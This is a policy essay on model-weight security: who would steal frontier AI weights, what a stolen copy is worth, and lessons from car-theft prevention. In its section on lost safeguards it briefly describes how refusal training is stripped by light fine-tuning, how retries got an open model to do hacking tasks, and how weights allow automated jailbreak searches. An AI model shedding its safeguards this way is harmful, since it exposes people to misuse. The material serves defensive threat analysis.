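# Making frontier AI model weights less worth stealing

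## Model weights, who would steal them, and how well they are guarded

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. They start as a huge set of more or less random values. The developer feeds the model huge amounts of text, and a training program repeatedly adjusts each value slightly until the model predicts the text well. Everything the model has learned, from French grammar to how to find a bug in a program, is stored in those values. To run the model, a computer needs the weights and the architecture, a much shorter description of how the numbers fit together, but nothing else from the training. Developers of frontier models (models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their time) therefore treat the weights as the thing to guard.

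A frontier model's weights can fit on one portable drive from an electronics shop. Press reports have often said that OpenAI's GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights, though OpenAI has never confirmed this. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, a model of that size takes up about 3.6 terabytes. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits shrinks the file to 0.9 terabytes, with some loss of quality.

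### What the file carries, and what it takes to run it

RAND, an American research institute with long ties to national security work, published *Securing AI Model Weights* in 2024. The report singles out the weights from everything else an AI company owns because copying them spares a thief the computing, data and research needed to produce them. Training GPT-4 would have taken a single graphics processor an estimated several thousand years, and it reportedly cost $78 million. Google's Gemini Ultra reportedly cost nearly $200 million. Producing the weights also required training text, rumored to exceed 10 terabytes for GPT-4, and years of research into better methods.

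Running the finished model is cheap by comparison. RAND put the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. At that price, the $78 million that reportedly went into training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words. These are estimates for 2023 models, but the file is valuable because training a model costs so much more than running it.

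To run stolen weights, a thief still needs chips and software. The weights have to fit in the chips' fast memory, and an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of it. Our 3.6-terabyte example would fill 45 H100s, and in practice the thief would need more because each conversation also takes up memory. The 4-bit version would fit on 12. The thief also needs serving software, which spreads the model over the chips and handles requests. Free programs do this for open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, but the thief would have to adapt them to an unpublished architecture. That is probably a modest obstacle. RAND considered the architecture harder to protect than the weights, since it is small enough for an engineer to remember and many employees have to know it. A thief might also infer it from the structure of the weights. Most of the measures in later sections aim to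 keep a thief from getting a working copy, meaning a stolen set of weights that runs at or near full quality.

The weights file does not contain the training data, the code or much of the know-how for building the next model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the RAND framework to that know-how. It found know-how much harder to contain than weights, which can sit on a few well-guarded servers, because know-how is scattered over documents, chat messages and people's memories. However, someone who studies stolen weights can learn some of the methods that went into them.

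### A theft that takes nothing away

The theft of model weights can go unnoticed because the thief only copies the file, and the owner's model keeps working as before. The only traces may be in the owner's network logs, which help only if somebody checks them and the thief has not altered them.

The theft of an AI model can be harder to discover than the theft of other trade secrets, because the model can run for years in a closed data center where no outsider will query it. Thefts of other trade secrets have often come to light when the stolen material turned up in a product. In 2011, the American company AMSC, which made control software for wind turbines, learned that its largest customer, the Chinese manufacturer Sinovel, had obtained the software through an AMSC employee in Austria. AMSC's engineers could find the software running on a turbine.

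Even so, some people in the industry seem to have relied on the older kind of discovery. The Washington Times (2024) reported a story that Edouard and Jeremie Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI had heard about a security official at an AI lab. The official was not worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembling the lab's own had appeared. The story passed through several people before it reached the newspaper, so it is weak evidence about the industry as a whole. But the official's reasoning could still mislead a lab, because an intelligence service with a stolen model has no reason to enter it in a public ranking.

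An owner also cannot get a stolen copy back. A court can order someone to delete the file, but it cannot know how many duplicates exist. Two leaks that RAND cited show how quickly a developer can lose control of its weights. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights for anyone to download. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and its chief executive confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. RAND counted at least one of these, and arguably both, as an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time. Both developers had already given the weights to outsiders, and neither leak was a break-in.

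By early December 2026, no leading developer had publicly confirmed that anyone had stolen a frontier model's weights from its own systems. This is only partly reassuring, because such a theft leaves little evidence.

### Who would steal weights

Four kinds of thief matter here. Criminals would want money, which they could get by selling the file, extorting the owner, or running the model for fraud and hacking without the developer's safeguards. Commercial rivals would want to avoid the cost of development. States might want a model for espionage or military work, or to help their own companies. Insiders, meaning employees and contractors with legitimate access, are defined by their position rather than their aim. They may act alone or for any of the other groups, as AMSC's employee did for Sinovel.

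RAND's framework sorts attackers by capability rather than motive. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff of frontier AI companies, and compiled a list of 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at weights. These include malicious code, stolen passwords, tampered equipment, physical entry and bribing staff. RAND included most of them on evidence that someone had used the method successfully in the real world. It included others because experts thought they were likely to emerge, or because several experts vouched for them without public proof.

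The framework defines five tiers of attacker and a security level for each, SL1 to SL5. A developer at a given level can probably withstand attackers in the matching tier.

| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy opportunity | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
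| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking services | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

Criminals mostly fall in the first three rows and states in the last two. Commercial rivals are harder to place, because a company that hires hackers may get no further than the third row, while one backed by a government can use that government's resources.

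The levels are based on expert judgment, not measurement. RAND scored who could carry out which attack by roughly averaging experts' opinions, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the attacks. The resources column is probably also out of date. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) concluded that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes an example from the same month, in which researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, broke into OpenAI. If a few people with a good model can now do what once took a large team, then the attackers SL3 has to stop are stronger than they were in 2024, and a developer that doesn't improve its security is moving down the scale.

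### How well the weights are guarded

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Brianna Rosen, who once worked on the National Security Council and has since examined both companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic disputed the account, saying that RAND made the assessments without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not independently verify the report.

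Anthropic's objection is fair, since an outsider can miss defenses as easily as weaknesses, and a rating from anonymous sources is hard to check. But it has little bearing on whether the weights are safe from states, because Anthropic had already addressed that in the weight security appendix of its *Risk Report* (2026). According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security specialist's blog post about the document, Anthropic designed its protections against cybercriminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate espionage. It placed sophisticated insiders out of scope, along with states using novel chains of zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about. Anthropic added that no frontier developer meets the higher standard of protecting against these attackers.

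Anthropic's own standard, ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), is easily confused with RAND's SL3. RAND's level includes insiders, but Anthropic's leaves out sophisticated ones. By the company's own description, then, "just below SL3" looks about right, at least for Anthropic. The dispute matters most for less capable thieves, because everyone involved seems to agree that a determined state could get past the companies' defenses. It is less certain how reliably the companies would stop a well-organized criminal group or a dishonest employee.

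The appendix lists ten controls, including caps on how much data can leave the network, a rule that two people must approve access to weights, lists of the only programs allowed to run, and hourly re-authentication for powerful cloud accounts. Anthropic attached caveats to at least six of them and blacked out those caveats in the public version, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, so outsiders can't tell how well those controls work. The company expects protecting the weights to get harder because it keeps adding computing sites whose operators differ in how mature their security is. And as it closes off other ways to get a model's abilities without safeguards, such as distillation (training another model on its outputs), stealing the weights becomes comparatively more attractive.

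In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential for sending requests to a model. The key gave them roughly two weeks of access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. They could use the model but not copy it, and nobody took any weights. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and shut it off within 90 minutes.

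In TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, Edouard Harris and his co-authors warned that thieves could steal models from today's leading data centers, and probably from those under construction. Harris thought it might be impossible to refit some sites to the necessary security standard.

The companies have not moved up to SL4 or SL5 partly because of how it would affect their work. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports Rosen as saying that better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and restricting what employees can see, all of which could slow the development of new models. But Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, argued that the labs could do a lot more and should have to. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues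 expect protecting weights to hurt productivity less than protecting know-how, since a file in one place requires fewer restrictions on everyone's daily work.

### Raising the effort and lowering the reward

The RAND levels measure how hard a theft is, but criminologists have long used a wider set of options for preventing crime. The best-known list comes from Ronald Clarke, who developed situational crime prevention. This approach changes the circumstances of a crime so that it looks less worthwhile, without trying to change the criminal. In 2003 Clarke and Derek Cornish arranged it into five strategies with five techniques each.

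| Strategy | Techniques |
|---|---|
| Increase the effort | Harden targets; control access; screen exits; deflect offenders; control tools and weapons |
| Increase the risks | Extend guardianship; assist natural surveillance; reduce anonymity; use place managers; strengthen formal surveillance |
| Reduce the rewards | Conceal targets; remove targets; identify property; disrupt markets; deny benefits |
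| Reduce provocations | Reduce frustration and stress; avoid disputes; reduce temptation and arousal; neutralize peer pressure; discourage imitation |
| Remove excuses | Set rules; post instructions; alert conscience; assist compliance; control drugs and alcohol |

The first and third strategies matter most for weights. Capping outgoing traffic increases the effort needed to steal a very large file, by both hardening the target and screening the exit. Compartmentalization, which gives each person or system only what its task requires, also increases effort, by controlling access. Splitting the weights among several places hardens the target and also denies benefits, because a thief who steals only one part cannot run the model.

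Encryption that ties a model to particular chips works almost entirely by reducing the reward for theft. The thief may have the whole file and still be unable to use it, like a stolen phone that the network has blocked. Watermarks and fingerprints identify property, and they might also disrupt markets if buyers become wary of a copy that its owner can recognize. Keeping the most valuable abilities out of the file comes closest to removing the target. Shortening the time a copy stays valuable is another way to deny benefits.

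The remaining strategies apply mainly to insiders. Clear rules take away a contractor's excuse, and a company that treats its staff decently gives them fewer grievances to act on. Increasing the risks, through monitoring and the prospect of arrest, should also deter an employee or a criminal within reach of the police, but it does much less to deter a foreign intelligence officer working from their own country. Clarke designed his scheme for burglars, vandals and shoplifters, and whether it applies to states is an open question. Against states, though, increasing the effort and reducing the rewards are nearly the only strategies available. On effort, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has reached the security levels that RAND designed with states in mind.

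## What a stolen copy is worth, and to whom

Stolen weights have no market price, and their value depends heavily on who holds them. For example, a fraud gang has little use for faster AI research, and an intelligence service has no reason to sell subscriptions to the model. A working copy has eight main uses.

| Use | Who wants it most | What it takes besides the file |
|---|---|---|
| Run it for one's own work | States, rivals, criminals | Enough chips for one's own workload |
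| Sell access to it | Criminals | Chips for many users, a way to collect payment, customers |
| Remove its trained refusals | Criminals, states | A short extra round of training |
| Train it further for a special task | States, rivals | Training data, engineers, more chips than running it takes |
| Distill it into a new model | Rivals | Chips to produce the answers and to train the second model |
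| Study it for weaknesses | States, skilled criminals | Researchers, and access to the owner's live service |
| Speed up AI research | Rivals, states | An existing laboratory with a lot of computing power |
| Extort the owner | Criminals | Proof of possession and an anonymous way to collect the money |

The table leaves out insiders because they could steal for any of these purposes.

### What the thief leaves behind

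When people use a model through its developer's website or programming interface, the developer checks who is opening the account, scans requests and answers for signs of misuse with separate programs called classifiers, keeps logs, and bans users who break the rules. These protections run on the developer's servers and aren't part of the weights file, so a stolen copy comes without them. They only work for someone who controls access to the model. Open-weight models lack them for the same reason, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study from the British government's AI Security Institute.

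A stolen copy keeps the model's training to refuse harmful requests. But AISI noted that people who hold the weights can often reverse that training easily, typically by training the model a little more on examples in which it complies. Sometimes they don't need to retrain it. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some of the institute's hacking tasks, the testers tried again a few times until it complied.

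Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested the safeguards of an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Anthropic's Claude models with their safeguards in place. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so they have an interest in the comparison. A stolen copy of Claude would lack any protection that comes from filters on Anthropic's servers.

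### What rivals, states and extortionists would gain

Commercial rivals already get some of a model's value without stealing its weights. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distilling US models on an industrial scale. According to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, partly through a gray market of resellers. The agencies concluded that this had significantly shortened the companies' development times and lowered their training costs.

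The companies had to spread their requests over many routes and switch whenever a provider blocked one. With a stolen copy, a rival could query the model as often as its chips allowed. It could also see the model's full reasoning, which providers often hide, and the probability the model assigns to every possible next token, which makes distillation more efficient. The rival could then release the distilled model under its own name, which would be harder for outsiders to connect to a theft than a direct copy.

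A state with equally good models might still want the weights, because the owner's customers depend on the original. Someone with the weights can calculate how each change to a prompt shifts the model's answer, and use that to search automatically for prompts that defeat its training. Some of those prompts may also work on the owner's live service, though its filters would probably catch some.

Extortion requires the least equipment because the thief never has to run the model, only prove possession of it, for instance by sending the owner a sample of the weights. But the owner would be paying for a promise to delete a file that the thief could have copied many times. Ransomware gangs that threaten to publish stolen documents make the same kind of promise, and some of their victims pay anyway.

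### Running a copy for a few people or for many

Leading American developers rarely publish the size of their models, but Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is a reasonable stand-in. It has 2.8 trillion parameters (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). At 4 bits per parameter, it takes up 1.4 terabytes and would fill the memory of 18 Nvidia H100 chips. A thief would probably want about 24 chips, or three standard eight-chip servers, to leave memory for the conversations the model processes.

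An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Three servers with 24 of these chips in total might need 35 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, which is about as much as 30 American homes use on average. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour, the 24 chips would cost about $630,000 a year. A successful criminal group could afford that, and it would be a negligible expense for a state.

Those three servers can handle many conversations at once because the conversations share one loaded copy of the weights, and each adds only its own working memory and computation. When the servers reach capacity, the thief has to add another full set. The number of people one set can serve at once varies a lot with the model and the length of the conversations. If it is 200, then serving 100,000 people at once would require 500 sets, or 12,000 chips drawing around 18 megawatts. At that scale the thief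 needs a data center, a power contract and a chip supplier, all of which are hard to hide.

Selling access on a large scale is therefore realistic only for a company or a government, and few countries have chips to spare. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. A Chinese company that wanted to offer a stolen model to millions of customers would have to take chips from its own models. But an intelligence service that wants the model for a few hundred hackers and analysts needs only a tiny fraction of that 10%, so a national shortage of chips would not stop it.

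Hacking with a model takes little computing. One of AISI's tests is a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. A full-length attempt with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85 at the advertised price, so a hundred attempts would cost about $8,500. A criminal who steals weights for hacking therefore saves little money, but escapes the provider's monitoring and may get a stronger model than anyone will sell them.

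### How long a copy stays useful

A stolen copy's useful life is the time during which its holder couldn't get the same thing legally or more cheaply. It usually ends when someone publishes an equally good open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models lag by taking a model's score on a broad index of abilities and looking back to the day a publicly available closed model first reached it. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier open-weight flagship models trailed by two to four months when their weights came out.

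Other measurements of general ability give similar or somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months in October 2025 (*Open-weight models*) and at four months for the period since January 2026. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune their models to benchmarks they have seen, so the private results may be more accurate. If so, a stolen copy stays useful for longer than three months.

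For hacking, too, the lead is longer. In October 2026, Barry compared models for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and found that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was roughly level with the closed leaders of March and April. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cautioned that some scores came from only a few tests. AISI had estimated the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had broadly held in a later round of tests. Kimi's weights became public in November, five months after the Anthropic model it matched.

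These gaps limit what most criminals would gain. Kimi K3.1 Pro is free to download. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists Moonshot's price for access as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half of what Anthropic charges for Claude Opus 5.5. Someone selling access to a stolen model has to compete with that. Hackers also have free alternatives. In an Epoch AI test that Bogaart and colleagues described, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

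The useful life of a stolen model starts at the theft, so a model is worth more to a thief before its release. If an open-weight model catches up three months after the release, a thief who takes the model two months after its release has only a month left, while one who takes it as soon as the developer finishes it, two months before the release, has five months. Raschka noted that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the true lead could be longer than the public comparison suggests. A thief also has no legal alternative to stealing an unreleased model, whereas almost anyone can rent a released one from its owner.

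Models that a developer withholds are the extreme case. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organizations that defend software. Fasano and colleagues report that these organizations used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical programs before attackers had anything comparable. About five months later, the same researchers judged that GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities. An attacker who had stolen Mythos Preview in April could have looked for the same flaws while they were still open. By the fall the copy would no longer have given the attacker an advantage, but the attacker would have kept any documents stolen in the meantime and any hidden access to other people's networks.

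### How well weights fit the pattern of stolen goods

Ronald Clarke's *Hot Products* (1999) reviewed what burglars, shoplifters and car thieves take, and found that their favorites tend to be concealable, removable, available, valuable, enjoyable and disposable (CRAVED). A 1979 list had covered value, inertia, visibility and accessibility, but Clarke thought it paid too little attention to what thieves do with the goods afterwards.

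Stolen weights are extremely easy to conceal. Clarke observed that even the owner may not notice some thefts, such as a single coin taken from a full purse, and copying a file leaves nothing missing at all. Hiding the later use is harder for some thieves than for others. Car thieves rarely keep a stolen Rolls-Royce for themselves because it would attract attention outside their homes. A small company that suddenly offered a model as good as OpenAI's best would also attract attention, but a state running its copy in a closed facility would not.

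Model weights are less removable, at least over a network. In a story Clarke retold, robbers stopped attacking silver shipments in the American West once the mines cast the metal in 600-pound lumps. The size of a weights file gives it a little of the same protection. That protection is weaker against an employee who can plug in a drive than against an outsider who has to send data past the owner's monitoring, much as a burglar who comes at night can take whole cartons of whisky while a shoplifter can hide only a few bottles.

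Availability is harder to apply to frontier weights, because only a few companies have them but each keeps copies on many servers. Clarke expected thieves to take more of what they could easily reach. *Understanding Shoplifting of Fast-Moving Consumer Goods* tested his model on 7,468 products from 204 American supermarkets, and most of it held up, but shoplifters took more of the less available goods. This may be because stores guard popular items more closely, a complication Clarke had already raised. AI developers also guard their most capable models more closely, so a thief can tell from the restricted access which model is worth taking.

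Stolen weights are valuable, but how valuable depends on the thief's purpose. Thieves who dismantle cars often choose ones about five years old, when the parts are worth more than the whole car, but an old model has no comparable value. According to Epoch AI, a model that runs on a consumer graphics card can match a frontier model within a year of the frontier model's release.

Of Clarke's criteria, "enjoyable" fits model weights worst. Clarke noticed that burglars take televisions and leave microwave ovens of similar value, probably because thieves and their customers prefer things they can enjoy. Nobody enjoys a file of numbers in that way. The closest equivalent may be status, which Clarke mentioned as a motive for young thieves. Whoever posted Meta's LLaMA online in 2023 made no obvious money from it, and a person who wants only to show off or to make the model free for everyone doesn't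 need a buyer.

Clarke suspected that how much thieves steal may depend above all on disposability, the ease of selling the goods. Frontier weights are hard to sell. Few buyers have the chips to use them, and a buyer can't easily check the file before paying or be sure that the seller is not an undercover agent. The seller can also sell the same file again, so no buyer can count on being the only owner, and the price collapses if one of them publishes it. But a single committed buyer could change this. Clarke cited research in which car theft in a neighborhood went up when police posed as buyers of stolen cars. If a government let it be known that it would pay well for weights, it might likewise tempt employees who would otherwise never have considered stealing them.

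CRAVED has a more basic limit when applied to files, which a thief can sell and still keep. Someone who steals weights can run them, distill them and sell copies to several buyers, whereas a burglar who sells a television can no longer use it. Clarke's data also come from common crimes in which thieves choose quickly among many objects. Weight thefts are rare, and the thief probably picks the target months in advance, so CRAVED is better for identifying what makes weights attractive than for predicting how often someone will steal them.

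### A rule for the thief's payoff

A simple formula shows how the value of a copy combines with the difficulty and danger of stealing it:

expected gain = p × q × V − C − r × S

The thief has a chance p of getting the file, and a working copy would be worth V to them. They can use a share q of that value, where q is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for one that will not run. C is the cost of trying, whether or not the attempt succeeds. The chance that someone identifies the thief is r, and S is the thief's resulting loss from fines, prison, sanctions or lost business.

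In an invented example, a thief values a working copy at $500 million, has a 0.2 chance of getting it, could use 0.9 of that value, and would spend $20 million on the attempt. The chance of being identified is 0.3, which would cost the thief $50 million. The first part of the formula gives 0.2 × 0.9 × $500 million, or $90 million. Subtracting $20 million for the attempt and $15 million for the risk of being identified leaves an expected gain of $55 million. The table changes p, q and V and keeps the other figures the same.

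| Invented case | p | q | V | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy | 0.2 | 0.9 | $500m | $55m |
| Copy loses most of its usefulness | 0.2 | 0.3 | $500m | −$5m |
| Theft is half as likely to succeed | 0.1 | 0.9 | $500m | $10m |
| Both measures together | 0.1 | 0.3 | $500m | −$20m |
| Less useful copy, but a thief who values it far more | 0.2 | 0.3 | $5bn | $265m |

The thief breaks even when q equals (C + r × S) ÷ (p × V). For the $500 million thief that is 0.35, so a measure that leaves the copy with a third of its value is enough to make the thief expect a loss. For the $5 billion thief, q has to fall below 0.035, so the owner would probably need a measure that makes the copy nearly useless, not just worse. Even if identification were certain (r = 1), the $500 million thief would still expect to gain $20 million from a full copy.

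A thief may also be able to raise q after the theft. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that part of a model is worth far less to a thief than the whole, but it also shows that further training can restore a degraded copy for much less than it costs to train a new model. Suppose the $500 million thief gets a copy at 0.3 and can restore it to 0.9 for $10 million. The expected gain then rises from minus $5 million to $53 million, so the owner has to judge a measure by what the copy is worth after repair.

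The formula fits states poorly. An intelligence service does not have to earn a return on each operation, and attackers in RAND's top tier can spend up to $1 billion on one. Its officers rarely risk prison if they work from their own country, though their government may risk sanctions or retaliation. A state may also want the weights for a reason that has no price, such as finding out what an adversary's model can do. The formula can still describe how a service chooses between targets, because even a rich service has a limited number of skilled people, but no one outside the service can fill in the numbers.

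Thieves also act on the q they expect, which may be wrong. If an owner keeps a protection secret, a thief may still break in and take the file, then discover only later that it does not work. An advertised protection that is weaker than it sounds can still deter thieves until somebody tests it.

V is the least certain of these numbers. For a rival, V is at most roughly the cost of training its own model plus the value of the time saved. For a criminal, V is only the extra profit a stolen model would bring in compared with a free open-weight one, which could be close to zero. This range is so wide that the formula cannot predict whether a particular thief will try. It is more useful for comparing measures, because halving q reduces the expected gain by exactly as much as halving p, whatever V is.

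## Making theft harder: evidence from cars and homes, and what file size adds

Nobody has measured how well target hardening protects model weights, because no thefts from frontier developers have been confirmed. The best substitute is evidence from car theft. Victims in England and Wales report more than 90% of car thefts to the police, probably because their insurers require it. A European law also gave researchers something close to an experiment.

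### The engine immobilizer

An electronic immobilizer keeps a car's engine from starting without the key, which prevents hot-wiring, once a popular way to steal cars. In 1995 the European Union adopted a rule requiring an immobilizer in every new passenger car from October 1998. Manufacturers began installing them before the deadline, and in the Netherlands the share of new cars with one rose from about 20% in 1994 to 100% in 1998.

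*The Engine Immobilizer* (Van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) examines thefts of 24 car models in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008. Simply comparing cars with and without immobilizers would be misleading, because the protected cars are newer and thieves treat new and old cars differently. But the EU rule applied according to when a car was made, not how likely it was to be stolen, and the models got the device in different years. This allowed the study to separate the immobilizer's effect from the age of the car, the popularity of the model and the general level of theft in a given year. The study excluded models that got the immobilizer together with a major redesign.

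In the working paper, cars with an immobilizer had a 72% lower theft risk than cars without one. Part of this gap came from thieves moving to unprotected cars, whose risk rose by 26%, so the net reduction was 46%. These figures are differences in logarithms, which exaggerate large falls when read as percentages. The net reduction in ordinary percentages is about 37%, close to the 40% in the published version, *The engine immobiliser* (2016). According to that version, preventing one theft took immobilizers in 34 cars at 50 euros each, or 1,700 euros in total. Estimates of what a car theft costs society range from about 5,000 to 12,000 euros.

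Immobilizers reduced theft least for the cars that thieves wanted most. The reduction was about twice as large for small, cheap cars as for the rest, and for executive cars such as the BMW 5 Series it was so small it could have been zero. Police investigators had the impression that immobilizers mainly stopped joyriders and people who wanted a ride home after a night out. Professionals could steal the key or haul the car away on a flatbed truck. However, Morgan, Shaw and colleagues (2016) note in *Reducing criminal opportunity*, a report for the British Home Office, that a later version of the Dutch study also found a strong effect on thefts in which the car was never recovered, and professionals probably commit more of those.

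If weights are similar, moderate hardening should stop amateurs and many criminals. An intelligence service is more like the thief with the truck.

### Why half the cars had to be protected

Thieves outside the Netherlands also turned to older cars. *New Car Security and Shifting Vehicle Theft Patterns in Australia* (Kriven and Ziersch, 2007) compared 2000 with 2004, before and after Australia made immobilizers compulsory in new cars. Thefts of new cars fell, while theft shifted toward older models without immobilizers. In Britain, *Aging Vehicles* (Brown and Thomas, 2003) found that some theft shifted to both older and newer cars, but the overall gains outweighed this.

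Immobilizers first appeared around 1990, and Morgan and colleagues estimate that it took eight to fourteen years for half of all vehicles to have one. They compared police figures for the five years before and after that point.

| Country | Half of vehicles protected (estimate) | Change in thefts, five years before | Change in thefts, five years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | 2000 | −33% | −41% |
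| Scotland | 2000 | −31% | −35% |
| Netherlands | 2000 | −5% | −44% |
| Sweden | 2000 | +9% | −39% |
| Australia | 2000 | +9% | −46% |
| United States | 2006 | −2% | −34% |
| Canada | 2006 | −6% | −46% |

Thefts rose in some countries and fell in others before the halfway point, then fell by at least a third in all seven. The fall came later in the United States, which never required immobilizers, and in Canada, which required them only from 2007. This difference in timing makes it less likely that something else around 2000 caused the drop. In Australia, thefts kept rising until 2001, probably because plenty of unprotected cars were still available.

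But immobilizers caused only part of the fall. In England and Wales, car theft started falling after 1993, when fewer than 5% of vehicles had the device, and burglary fell at the same time. Morgan and colleagues tentatively attribute between a quarter and a half of the total drop in car theft there to immobilizers. They also think governments could have sped up the fall by requiring the device in old cars as well as new ones. West Germany had done this with steering locks in the 1960s, and thefts dropped faster there.

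### Houses have more ways in

The evidence on homes is weaker. Morgan and colleagues cite a 2012 review of efforts to protect people who had already been victims of crime. On average, these efforts reduced crime by a sixth relative to comparison groups. They worked best against burglary, especially when they included security improvements tailored to the home. But van Ours and Vollaard knew of no study showing that burglar alarms reduce burglary on their own.

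Combining devices may help. Another study that Morgan and colleagues cite found that cars with certain combinations, particularly an immobilizer and central locking, were up to 25 times less likely to be stolen than cars with no security. Some of that gap may be due to other differences between well-equipped cars and the rest, or between their owners.

Homes are harder to protect than cars partly because a burglar can choose between several doors and windows, while almost every car thief has to drive the car away. An immobilizer blocks that step, however the thief got into the car. Hackers also have many ways into an AI developer's systems, and RAND lists 38 attack vectors. But whichever one they use, they still have to send a very large file out to steal the weights, so outbound data transfer is a good place for a strong control.

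### How thieves caught up

Brown and Thomas considered the pessimistic theory that any new car security device works only until thieves teach each other how to beat it. The immobilizer held up longer than this might suggest. According to van Ours and Vollaard, thieves needed about ten years to find a way to disable it, by reprogramming the car's electronics. By 2016, tools for getting around immobilizers were for sale online, yet car thefts in England and Wales were still close to their lowest level in decades. Morgan and colleagues could not tell whether the money and planning these tools required put off casual thieves, or whether word had not spread yet.

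Thefts have since risen. Bodyshop Magazine's *Nearly 100,000 vehicle thefts reported in a year* gives survey estimates of 58,000 stolen vehicles in England and Wales in 2016–17 and about 96,000 in the year to June 2025. The latest figure is probably still less than half the level of the mid-1990s. Many newer cars unlock and start when the key is nearby, and thieves can use electronic devices to relay the signal from a key inside the owner's house. The immobilizer still works, but the car responds as if the key were there. According to Police Professional's *Electronic devices used in vehicle thefts to be banned*, thieves manipulated the signal from a remote locking device in 40% of vehicle thefts in 2022/23. Britain has made it a crime to make, possess or supply such devices, as Auto Express' *Keyless car theft devices outlawed at last* reports.

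So part of the gain disappeared when manufacturers added a convenient feature that thieves could exploit. AI developers add features, suppliers and computing sites all the time, and any of these could undo an older protection. Developers may also have less than ten years before attackers catch up, because hackers can share a new technique online within hours and AI now helps them find new ones.

### Almost no experiments on computer crime

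Direct evidence from computer crime would be better, but there is very little. *What Works in Situational Cybercrime Prevention?* (2021), a review by the Dutch crime research institute NSCR, looked for studies that measured crime before and after an intervention and compared the results with a similar control group. Only experiments with warning banners met this standard.

In the hacking experiments, researchers set up decoy computers that randomly showed each intruder a deterrent banner such as "you are being watched", a neutral banner or no banner. The banners had mixed effects on how often intruders broke in, how often they returned and how many commands they typed, but significantly shortened the time they spent inside. Banners aimed at young people also seem to have stopped a rise in attacks that knock websites offline.

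Banners work on the offender's fear of getting caught or take away an excuse, but they don't make a computer harder to break into. So as of 2021, no study that met NSCR's standard had tested whether making a computer harder to break into reduces crime overall. It very likely stops some attacks, but we don't know how many of those attackers give up and how many go elsewhere. People who come across a decoy computer are also probably much less determined than a group that has chosen a particular AI company.

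### Coverage across developers

The car studies suggest that the number of protected targets matters as much as how well each one is protected. A developer with excellent security protects its own weights, but a thief who would be satisfied with any frontier model can try a competitor instead. Protecting half of the developers would probably achieve less than protecting half of the cars did, because thieves can copy weights. Having fewer easy cars to steal reduces thefts, but a single weak developer may be enough to supply everyone who wants a model.

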